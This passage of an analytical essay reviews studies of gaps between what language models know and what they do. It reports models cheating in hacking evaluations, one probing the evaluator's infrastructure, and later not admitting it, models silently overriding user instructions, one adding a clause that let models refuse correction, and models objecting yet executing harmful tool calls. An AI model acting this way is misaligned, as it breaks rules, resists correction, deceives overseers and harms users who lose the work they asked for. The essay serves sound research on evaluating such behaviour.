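On this evidence, the models failed mainly because they had little idea when they needed help. They generally did what they said they would. Cheng and colleagues trust the probe more than the models' answers because models are bad at reporting their internal states, and because asking the question changed up to 49% of the decisions. Those are reasonable grounds for caution about using the answers to explain ordinary behaviour. But if a model can't state its need for a tool and doesn't act on that need, the probe is the only evidence that it knows.

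Asking models first whether they need a tool can also make them less accurate. Sun and colleagues told models to reason about this before acting, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. It fell because the models said they would call a tool and then failed to write a valid call. This is a literal say-do gap, and incompetence at producing the required format explains it well.

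### Will the price go up?

Asking first works much better when the model can answer the question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave twelve models 40 questions about whether an asset's price would rise over the next few weeks. Short-term price movements are close to a coin flip, and Aggarwal balanced the set so that half the prices rose. The model could give the client its best probability, search the web, or decline, saying that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. The search tool couldn't return anything about the future, so declining was the intended answer.

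| What the model saw | Chose to give a forecast |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models gave the client a price forecast about 48 percentage points more often with the full panel than with the bare question. Yet they were hardly more confident about the price, as the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

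Models forecast more often when they saw the full panel of market indicators, even when its numbers came from the wrong date. In a separate experiment on 24 events, they gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a few indicators and 37.6% of the time with the full panel. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with figures from another date, they still gave a forecast 36.8% of the time. The replacement numbers looked plausible, so this doesn't mean that the models ignored a visible error.

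The models behind these averages differed widely. In the 24-event experiment, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, while four models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. How often a model gave a forecast also depended on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one for 45.8% of the full panels in that experiment but for none of the questions in a later set on cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one for 12.5% in the first set and 86.1% in the second. The two models' order probably wouldn't have reversed if a fixed wish to sound decisive were behind the forecasts.

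Giving a forecast isn't necessarily acting against what the model knows, either. The first option asked for the "best directional probabilistic call", and a reply of "52%" barely favours one side. Aggarwal counts such a reply as a commitment, but the full-panel figure falls from 54.0% to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% are counted. Declining was still the better choice, because it would have made clear to the client that the outcome was unpredictable, and the forecasts scored slightly worse than answering "50%" every time. But in most cases the gap is between a hedged answer and a clear refusal, which is milder than "commitment" suggests.

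### Asked first, the models decline

Aggarwal then told the models to decide, before acting, whether anyone could know the answer. Given the full panel, they called the outcome unknowable 90% of the time. After saying so, they gave a forecast in only 4 of 910 cases (0.4%) across the bare questions and full panels combined, and in 0.9% of the full-panel cases.

Overall, the instruction cut forecasts on the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. If these figures describe the same responses, the models' classifications explain nearly all the forecasts that remained:

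after "unknowable": 90% × 0.9% ≈ 0.8 points

after any other classification: 10.2 − 0.8 = 9.4 points

The second group contains only about 10% of the responses, so the models gave a forecast in roughly 94% of them. They acted on their classification whatever it was, and most of the remaining errors were wrong classifications.

This favours the view that the models had not been consulting what they knew. If a model gave forecasts to appear useful to the client, writing "nobody can know this" should not stop it, because the forecast would be just as welcome. If it had never considered whether the price was predictable, considering the question should change its behaviour, and the models' behaviour did change.

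The original answer format made this kind of oversight likely because it put the decision first, the probability second, and a one-sentence reason last. A model that didn't reason privately had to choose before writing anything about whether the price was predictable, while the panel gave it plenty of material for a forecast.

Other explanations are less plausible. In the later set, the models answered almost every question that the panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and were nearly always correct, so they could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The extra length of the instruction wasn't responsible either, because a paragraph of the same length telling the models to "be thorough and diligent" reduced forecasts only to 47.6%.

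That comparison doesn't rule out one version of the goal reading, in which a model trying to please declines because it infers that the client doesn't want guesses. It could infer this from an instruction to check whether the answer is knowable, but not from an instruction to be diligent. Aggarwal could test this by telling the models that the client dislikes guesses, without asking them to classify anything. If forecasts fell just as far, that inference would be enough to explain the result.

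Llama-3.1-8B stuck to its "no" about the search tool even when that answer was wrong, so a model may follow whatever it has just written. The 0.4% figure therefore shows that a written judgement strongly influences the next decision. The evidence that the judgement was knowledge is its accuracy of about 90%, along with the questions the models correctly treated as answerable.

Training can get a model to make this check routinely. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it then gave no forecasts on the original 40 questions. But when the format left no space for reasoning, models from some training runs no longer declined reliably and often made a pointless search instead. In one run with a slightly smaller training set, the model gave a forecast for all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions. The trained model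 apparently needed space to make the judgement before acting on it.

### The right treatment, but only in the reasoning

In medicine, refusing to commit to a decision can be a mistake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 single-turn decisions about cancer care in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Most of the decisions came from treatment guidelines, and the rest came from published cases of colorectal cancer. They counted a "knowledge-to-action gap" whenever the correct next step appeared in the model's reasoning but the scoring program didn't mark its decision correct.

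This happened on 3.1% to 9.1% of the questions, depending on the model. The gap was largest in cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one among them, then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this was because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

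Both ends of the range are hard to interpret. A doctor who lists every reasonable treatment will usually mention the right one, even without knowing which it is. The scoring program matches text, so it can't easily distinguish a model that has chosen the right step from one that has only named it. Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's marks and mostly agreed with them, but they checked the marks for final decisions, not for whether the reasoning showed knowledge.

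Asking for more information also may not always have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that when a question has several permitted treatments, the model must choose the one that suits the patient. But they also count these questions among the 84% of guideline items that call for more information before acting. If some of those cases lacked a fact needed to choose a treatment, the model was right to list the options and wait.

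The percentages look small partly because they are shares of all the questions, including the many on which the model never mentioned the right step. Qwen 3.6-Plus answered about 31% of all the questions correctly. Even if its reasoning contained the right step every time it did so, the gap as a share of the questions where the right step appeared would be

9.1 ÷ (9.1 + 31) ≈ 23%

That rate is more useful for measuring a knowing-doing gap, and it would be even higher if the reasoning behind some of the correct decisions lacked the step.

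### A hazard probe and a missed alarm

A second medical study seems to have found a much larger gap. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and notes, of which 144 described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but its written responses caught only 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

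The subtraction doesn't work, because the two figures have different units. Neither can be set beside the oncology result, either:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1–9.1% | Right step in the reasoning, decision not marked correct | All 2,005 oncology questions |
| 98.2% | The hazardous case gets the higher probe score | Pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case |
| 45.1% | The response raises an alarm | The 144 hazardous cases |

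AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, whereas the share of hazards caught also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a nurse has 400 patients, 144 of them with hazards, and ranks them all perfectly by risk but calls a doctor only for the 65 most urgent. The nurse's AUROC is 100%, and the share of hazards caught is 65 out of 144, or 45.1%. The 55-point difference reflects the nurse's caution about raising alarms, not misjudged risk.

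Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right on about 96% of the cases and the responses on about 70%, which still leaves a gap of 26 points. Some of that gap comes from how Basu and colleagues graded the responses. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Under a refined version of the program, the model caught 72.9% of the hazards. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible response might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

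The probe's score may be inflated too. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised who had written the text, and called every physician-written case hazardous, would be right about 92% of the hazards and 73% of the harmless cases. Its AUROC would be

(0.92 + 0.73) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

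without any medical knowledge. The actual probe already scored 0.96 at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, so it may have relied heavily on vocabulary and style.

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards by editing the model's activations. Their most successful method fixed 19 of the 79 misses but undid 4 of the 65 correct alarms. At a lower strength, it did no better than a random edit. The edit was based on the difference between caught and missed hazards, not between hazardous and harmless cases, so it only indirectly tests whether the model used the information the probe had found.

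A better comparison would use only the physician-written cases and have the model rate the urgency of each one from 0 to 100. Researchers could then calculate an AUROC for the model's ratings and another for the probe. If the model ranked the cases nearly as well as the probe, most of the missed alarms would come from the model's threshold for raising an alarm. If it ranked them much worse, the probe would have detected information that the model couldn't use even when asked directly.

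## Rules and instructions: stating a prohibition and breaking it

Following a rule such as "don't touch anything outside the test system" takes no arithmetic and no guess about an opponent. So when a model breaks a rule it can state, people suspect that it was pursuing another goal more often than they do with any other kind of knowing-doing gap.

The strength of the evidence for that reading depends on when the model stated the rule. If it wrote "this is forbidden" and then did it anyway, the rule was already in its context when it acted. If it called the action forbidden only when asked, it may have worked that out in response to the question, like the NetHack agents that could explain the danger of rotten food in a separate chat.

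### Five models and a hidden flag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. A model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model read the reasoning and actions from each run and identified attempts to cheat. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

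All five models cheated in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some attempts were simple internet searches for a solution. Others targeted systems unrelated to the task, including the one running the test. In the most extreme case, AISI had mistakenly set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

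This looks more like a model trying to get the flag and giving the rules too little weight than a model lacking competence. A workaround with several steps takes skill and would bring the model closer to the flag, whereas walking into a wall did not bring the figure in the maze closer to any goal.

Ignorance is harder to rule out, because the task tells the model to break into systems and it could misjudge which ones it is allowed to attack. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Constantin's summary that most models "would not admit" any wrongdoing suggests concealment more strongly than AISI's wording does.

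If a model calls its shortcut acceptable, its statement matches its action, so the run doesn't show a knowing-doing gap, though the model may still be lying. Only runs where the model called the action wrong could show a gap, and in these interviews it did so only after it had acted.

The reasoning that the models wrote before acting is better evidence, though it often contained nothing relevant. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons from one step to the next, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. But AISI also found cases in which a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. These cases are the strongest evidence for the goal reading in the AISI tests. Even so, it matters what the model concluded, because a model that decided the action wasn't cheating would have been mistaken about the rules.

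AISI could have the models classify each risky action as permitted or forbidden before taking it. When Aggarwal did something similar with price forecasts, the models in that study almost never acted against their own classification. If the cheating also stopped in AISI's test, the models had probably not been checking the rules. If they wrote "forbidden" and carried on, that would be much stronger evidence that getting the flag took priority over following the rules.

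AISI says others had reported this kind of behaviour in frontier models more than a year earlier. It also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that tests frontier models.

### What is a later admission worth?

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model recognised it was breaking a rule when it acted. We ask, and it admits that the action was wrong. How much that should change our minds depends on how often it would have said the same thing if it *hadn't* recognised this at the time. If a model admits it 90% of the time when it knew and 30% of the time when it didn't, Bayes' rule raises our estimate from 50% to 75%:

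(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

But a model that answers by rereading the transcript can spot the violation even if it missed it at the time. If the two rates are 80% and 70%, our estimate rises only to about 53%. Denials are also weak evidence, because a model might deny a violation to hide it or because it still doesn't see it.

### Orders that the model quietly changed

A model can also break an instruction without saying so. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clearly worded business tasks, such as writing an HR policy or drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. A model "silently overrode" an instruction if it weakened or altered the user's request without flagging the change.

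Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 62 of the 145 tasks (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 on 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with a high of 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. The two Claude figures count tasks with missing results as cases where the model followed the instruction. Excluding those tasks raises the figures to 46.3% and 35.8%.

AlShikh has a commercial interest in this result. The MIT Technology Review speaker profile *Waseem AlShikh* lists AlShikh as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer. Writer sells AI agents to large companies and runs them on its own language models, so it competes for the same customers as Anthropic, which makes Claude. This is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Repeating it would be especially useful because deciding whether a draft has "weakened" an instruction takes judgement.

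The differences between subjects are informative:

| Subject | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Deep HR | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All 12 business areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

In all four of these areas, a harsh document can hurt an employee, a patient or a customer. Carelessness alone would not obviously explain why the Claude models' changes cluster there, and it should have led less capable models to make just as many. My guess is a mild version of the goal reading, in which the model aims for a document it considers fair or safe and softens whatever doesn't fit.

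AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns of conversation. Claude admitted substituting its own judgement in 49 of them (75.4%), and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in another 13. Claude made all of these statements under pressure from a user who had already said what was wrong, and a model that tends to agree with complaints would also produce many admissions. Making the same complaint about drafts that followed the instruction exactly would show how often Claude admits to overrides that never happened.

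In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help with an experiment on making models more willing to accept correction. Claude added a clause that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent, which undermined the experiment. When pressed, Claude admitted adding the clause, said that the notes recorded no reason for it, and guessed that it had copied something common. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes. Claude's explanation can't confirm or rule this out, because Claude reconstructed it from the notes.

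The silence isn't good evidence of concealment either, because models seem to commonly leave problems unmentioned even when they have nothing to gain from hiding them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models contradictory instructions. The models were good at detecting the conflicts, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 91.5% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but they rarely told the user about a conflict or asked what to do.

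Payment terms would make a good test of whether Claude is softening documents to protect the customer or drifting towards standard wording. Suppose most contracts allow 30 days, and users ask for either 10 or 90. Drift should move both terms towards 30, while softening should lengthen the 10 days and leave the 90 unchanged.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool

In AlShikh's study, the model changes the document without comment. A model can also state an objection to a request and still carry it out. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 harmful workplace requests, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. Each request came in five languages, under six social-pressure conditions (including one with no pressure), and with two system prompts, one of which included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The models had 21 ordinary office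 tools, none of them harmful in itself.

In 16,822 cases, the models called a tool to change or send something, with at least one meaningful setting. A language model judge sorted these cases into plain compliance (86.19%), a harmful action alongside a refusal or ethical objection (8.57%), a redirection to something harmless (4.07%) and unclear cases (1.17%). In one case from the second group, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

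| Model | Substantive tool calls | Share with an objection and a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,815 | 8.76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.08% |
| Mistral Large | 563 | 0.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | undefined |

The problem is concentrated in some models, which the average does not show. The first two models in the table account for about half of the roughly 1,440 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, like GPT-5.4, made no substantive calls.

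It would also be a mistake to read 8.57% as the chance that a model acts against its own refusal. It is a share of tool calls, and most refusals never led to one. The models made no tool call of any kind in about 176,600 of the 194,368 completed trials. If three-quarters of those contained a refusal, the rate would be

1,440 ÷ (1,440 + 132,400) ≈ 1%

On that assumption, models that objected nearly always kept to their objection.

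The exact count is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that a third of the cases the judge had placed in the objecting group didn't belong there, and that the judge had missed about one in eight that did. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 12.89%, with a range from about 5% to 24%. Two other judges, from different companies, put slightly fewer cases in the group than the original judge did. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the harmful calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with an objection changed something, compared with 74% of all substantive calls.

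The label doesn't show that the objection came first. A model could call a tool, read the simulated result and continue for up to five rounds, and the judge then read its final text together with all its calls. So in many cases the model may have set the filter and then written that it couldn't help with discrimination. That would be inconsistent, but it wouldn't show that the model had already identified the objection when it acted. Bonás and colleagues have released the raw responses, so other researchers could check which came first in each case.

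For some models, the rate of harmful actions also depends heavily on language. Under the prompt that told it to refuse unethical requests, Llama 3.1 8B took a harmful action in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. A likely explanation is that the model learned to refuse mainly from English text, and that what it learned only partly controls its tool calls in other languages. A settled aim of carrying out harmful requests is less likely, because it would be expected to appear in English too.

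### Fifty answers of "EU"

Models sometimes break instructions for reasons unrelated to any preference they might have. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to give a particular answer to every question, for example "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had answered "EU", as if the model had written them, and asked one more question.

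The 13 models followed instructions of this kind 27% of the time, averaged over the different numbers of inserted turns. Rates ranged from 99% for Llama 3.3 70B to 1% for Qwen3 235B. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction more than half the time until there were 16 contrary turns, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed it half the time or less after one.

Camassa and Shiller suggest that the model writes "EU" because it is copying earlier text. Transformers contain components called induction heads, which detect earlier text similar to the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. When every previous question ends in "EU", these components make "EU" more likely again, which works against the instruction. The transcript alone might suggest that the model was defying the user, but it's hard to think of a goal that writing "EU" would serve.

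Their follow-up experiments fit this account, although they didn't measure the components themselves. The three models in the follow-up were easily diverted from the task when they had to classify each question with a single word, even though this required them to read the question. They stayed on task better when they had to write varied sentences about a fixed topic, which left less to copy word for word and let them ignore the question altogether.

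(A model might also take the user's silence after 50 wrong answers as a sign that the instruction no longer applied. That would be quite sensible, but it is a stretch after a single turn.)

Letting the model reason first helped a lot:

| Instructions followed | Fixed answers, no reasoning | Fixed answers, with reasoning | Longer tasks, no reasoning | Longer tasks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
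| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

(Another of the paper's tables gives 10% instead of 17% for GPT-5.2.) Hermes still dropped to following the instruction half the time or less after 31 contrary turns on the fixed answers and 22 on longer tasks, such as translating or writing code. In some cases it reasoned through the conflict correctly but still gave the copied answer.

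This knowing-doing gap is as clear as any in the rule-breaking experiments. Hermes reached the right conclusion before it answered, so it did not work out the rule in hindsight. But copying could still explain the answer, and this is also the case where the goal explanation is least plausible.

Long-running agents can have the same problem. For example, a user might tell a coding agent never to edit a shared file when its log already contains ten edits, made by mistake or by another agent. If the agent edits the file again, it will seem to be deliberately ignoring the instruction, but it may be copying the earlier edits, as Gemma 2 2B did with repeated button presses. Removing the ten edits from the log would test this, because the agent should stop editing the file if it was copying and edit it again if it had another reason to.

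Copying from the context can't explain the first violation, because there is no earlier violation to copy. The first attempt to cheat in an AISI run is therefore more informative than the fifth. This also counts against copying as an explanation for AlShikh's one-off drafts.

### When copying and preference mix

Copying doesn't explain everything in Camassa and Shiller's own results either. They also told models to answer "I love being helpful" against a pattern of "I hate being helpful", then swapped the two, and did the same with statements that the earth is round or flat. If only copying mattered, the swap should make no difference.

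Which sentence the instruction called for made no difference for Gemma-3 27B. But Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when it called for the agreeable or true sentence and 6% of the time when it called for the other one. The alternative to following the instruction was to follow the pattern, so Claude gave the agreeable or true sentence roughly nine times in ten, whether the instruction or the pattern called for it. With "USA" and "EU", where neither answer is nicer or truer, the published averages imply that Claude followed the instruction about 59% of the time.

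So the same model sometimes breaks an instruction because of the pattern and sometimes because of the content, and the swap lets us tell the two apart. This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude wants to avoid saying that the earth is flat, since training may simply have made that sentence improbable. But the behaviour depends on what the sentence means, as we would expect from a preference, and copying alone wouldn't produce it. The effect also depends on the format. When the models had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful within longer answers, the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 shrank to one percentage point.

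### Predicting one's own disobedience

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The models' answers were predictions of their own behaviour rather than statements of the rule.

The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Predicting "the pattern" every time would have been right about 73% of the time, because the models mostly followed the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B showed a say-do gap in the other direction, usually obeying the instruction after predicting that it would break it. It predicted in only 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%.

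Llama's announcements about what it would do had little to do with what it did next. This suggests caution about treating a statement like "I am going to ignore the user's instruction" as a confession of intent, as many people would if the agent then ignored the instruction. Asking models to predict their behaviour also changed it. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 23 percentage points more often after making a prediction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 27 points less often.

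### Professed values and everyday choices

Values are less specific than rules, and people often fail to live up to theirs. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared professed values with chosen actions in ten models and a group of Americans. A standard questionnaire measured how strongly each of them professed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then responded to dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. The full set, ValAct-15k, has 15,000 questions, each with four actions that reflect different values.

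Each model or person therefore has two lists of ten scores, one for professed values and one for chosen values. The correlation between the lists would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. It was 0.32 on average for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks. Squaring these correlations shows that professed values account for about 10% of the variation in the models' choices and 17% of the variation in the people's.

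People hold several values at once, and which one matters depends on the situation. Someone who ticks "tradition" on a questionnaire may still give sensible advice about a pension. The human figure is therefore not evidence that people who choose against a professed value secretly serve some other goal, and the similar figure for models is no better as evidence of hidden aims.

The dilemmas may cause much of the mismatch. The ten models, each from a different company, favoured the same kinds of action overall, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and the average human profile matched theirs at 0.99. The most likely reason for this agreement is that some of the options were better advice. Individual people varied far more, but some of that variation was noise, since they gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

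The people filled in the questionnaire before they saw the dilemmas, so they may have remembered the values they had professed. The models answered every question in a fresh session, so their professed values were not in the prompt when they chose.

In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, four models picked the action that best reflected a given value 88.7% of the time. When told to play a person who strongly holds that value, they picked that action slightly less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average drop, at 3.9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and interpret it as unwillingness. But the two instructions don't always have the same right answer. Someone who cares deeply about achievement might still put a sick child before a deadline, and a model playing that person well should sometimes do the same.

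## When acting against a stated fact is evidence about goals

If a model playing an ambitious person puts a sick child before a deadline, it might be resisting the role or playing it well. We can't tell from the choice alone, because a choice depends on both the agent's goals and how it decides what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can separate an agent's goals from its way of deciding without further assumptions.

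### An agent that never tries anything new

Take a bandit player that presses the red button every turn and never tries green. Armstrong and Mindermann would describe it with a *reward function*, which scores each action by how much the agent values it, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour. A competent planner picks the actions with the highest scores, but a planner can also be muddled or even perverse. At least four combinations produce the same presses:

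| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Familiar buttons | Picks what it values most |
| New buttons | Picks what it values least |
| Anything at all | Repeats its last press |
| The highest total payout | Underrates what it could learn from a new button |

An agent that values familiar buttons fits the goal reading, and one that underrates what it could learn fits the weak-competence reading. The perverse agent, which values new buttons and avoids them, seems absurd, but its behaviour is identical. Write R for the reward function, p for the planner and p(R) for the behaviour they produce together. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we also reverse the reward function, the two reversals cancel:

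−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Every explanation of an agent's behaviour therefore has a counterpart that fits the behaviour equally well but in which the agent wants exactly the opposite. Watching the agent in more situations won't help, because this is true even if the observer already knows what it would do in every situation.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs barely lengthen the program, so the twin is about as simple as the original. "Repeats its last press, whatever it values" may be simpler still, since it contains little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. A preference for simplicity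 would therefore tend to favour the useless explanations. (They argue for this last step informally and don't prove it, and program lengths also depend on the programming language.)

Even if several explanations predict the same behaviour, the choice between them matters once someone changes the agent. If training makes the bandit player better at getting what it values, a player that values familiar buttons will keep pressing red, while one that values payouts will start trying green.

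People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. When a man runs onto the platform as his train leaves, we assume that he wanted to catch it. Such assumptions may be less reliable for language models, which make some mistakes that people wouldn't.

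### Assuming which mistakes are possible

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* how much an observer can infer after making some of these assumptions. Their program takes many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, and calculates how well each one explains the observed choices.

One of the weaknesses is *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes rewards much more tempting when they are close. In a simple version, the agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. It then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110 ÷ 32 ≈ 3.4 and 100 ÷ 31 ≈ 3.2. When day 30 comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

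The team applied this to a grid world with places to eat. An agent called Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to another branch slightly closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café when she set out but gave in to temptation when she got near the donuts.

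In another example, the program was given data on an agent that chose donuts twice and the café once, and it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A standard method, which treated departures from the best choice as random noise, inferred a preference for donuts. The program can also account for false beliefs. For example, an agent that walks towards a closed noodle shop may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed.

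Evans and colleagues' model of choice avoids the problem of perverse twins. It uses the same kind of exponential rule as in the maze, but multiplies each expected value by a number α, which ranges from 0 (random choices) towards infinity (perfect choices). A perverse planner would need a negative α, and the program doesn't allow one. The program also needs a list of possible weaknesses and a probability for each combination before it processes any choices. In one check, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for routes like Alice's. That supports the assumptions for people, but it relies on the shared human judgement that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't derive from behaviour.

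For a language model, the list would need different entries, including copying a repeated answer and favouring the letter A. If the list omitted the bias towards A, the program could only explain Llama's choices in the two-action games as noise or an unusual preference about payoffs. Okcu and colleagues' maze method has this weakness because it allows only for random error, and they acknowledge that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

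The evidence is more encouraging for simple decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines how to infer the way a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other from a series of separate yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Under certain conditions, an observer can work this out exactly, even if the person's decisions aren't optimal, and it's easier when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, almost any nurse will call a doctor about an obvious overdose, so we learn more from borderline cases about how a nurse weighs a missed hazard against a false alarm.

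### Measuring the skill on its own

Researchers can measure an agent's competence instead of assuming it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how well models performed each part of a task separately, then checked whether they did as well on those parts within the whole task.

In the simplest task, a model had to pick two blocks from a set of three to five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure any block as often as it liked. Each measurement was noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the prompt explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate.

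Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 cm high. A model that measures each block once will rank the 7 cm block above the 8 cm one about 17% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than 1%.

To find out how well each model could measure, the team also asked it just to estimate the height of a block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. They then defined goal-directedness as

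(model's result − random result) ÷ (simulated result − random result)

With these three blocks, a random tower averages 16 cm. If the simulation averages 16.9 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

The team ran eight models 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers. This is a knowing-doing gap much like Gemma's "We'll explore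 these later" in the bandit game.

Everitt and colleagues describe the models' lack of measurements as unwillingness. The scores don't establish that, because combining skills is itself a skill. A student may be good at reading graphs and at algebra but struggle with a question that needs both. The team read the logs and found that the models almost always had the right general approach, and separate checks ruled out longer prompts as the cause. But the models could still lack competence in other ways, such as judging poorly when an estimate is good enough. The team also acknowledges that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which could conflict with the goal of building a good tower.

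The score can also be too high. A model that stops measuring early even when its only task is to estimate a height will seem less capable than it is. The simulated tower will then be worse, which raises the model's score.

Changing the prompt gives a little more evidence about effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tower task when the team told it to "really go for it" and worse when they said its answer didn't matter. Neither prompt taught it how to measure, so it evidently didn't always use the ability it had. But even with the encouraging prompt, it stayed well below the simulated result, which suggests that low effort explains only part of the gap.

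All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The team also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's replies.

### When a wrong move fits a wrong map

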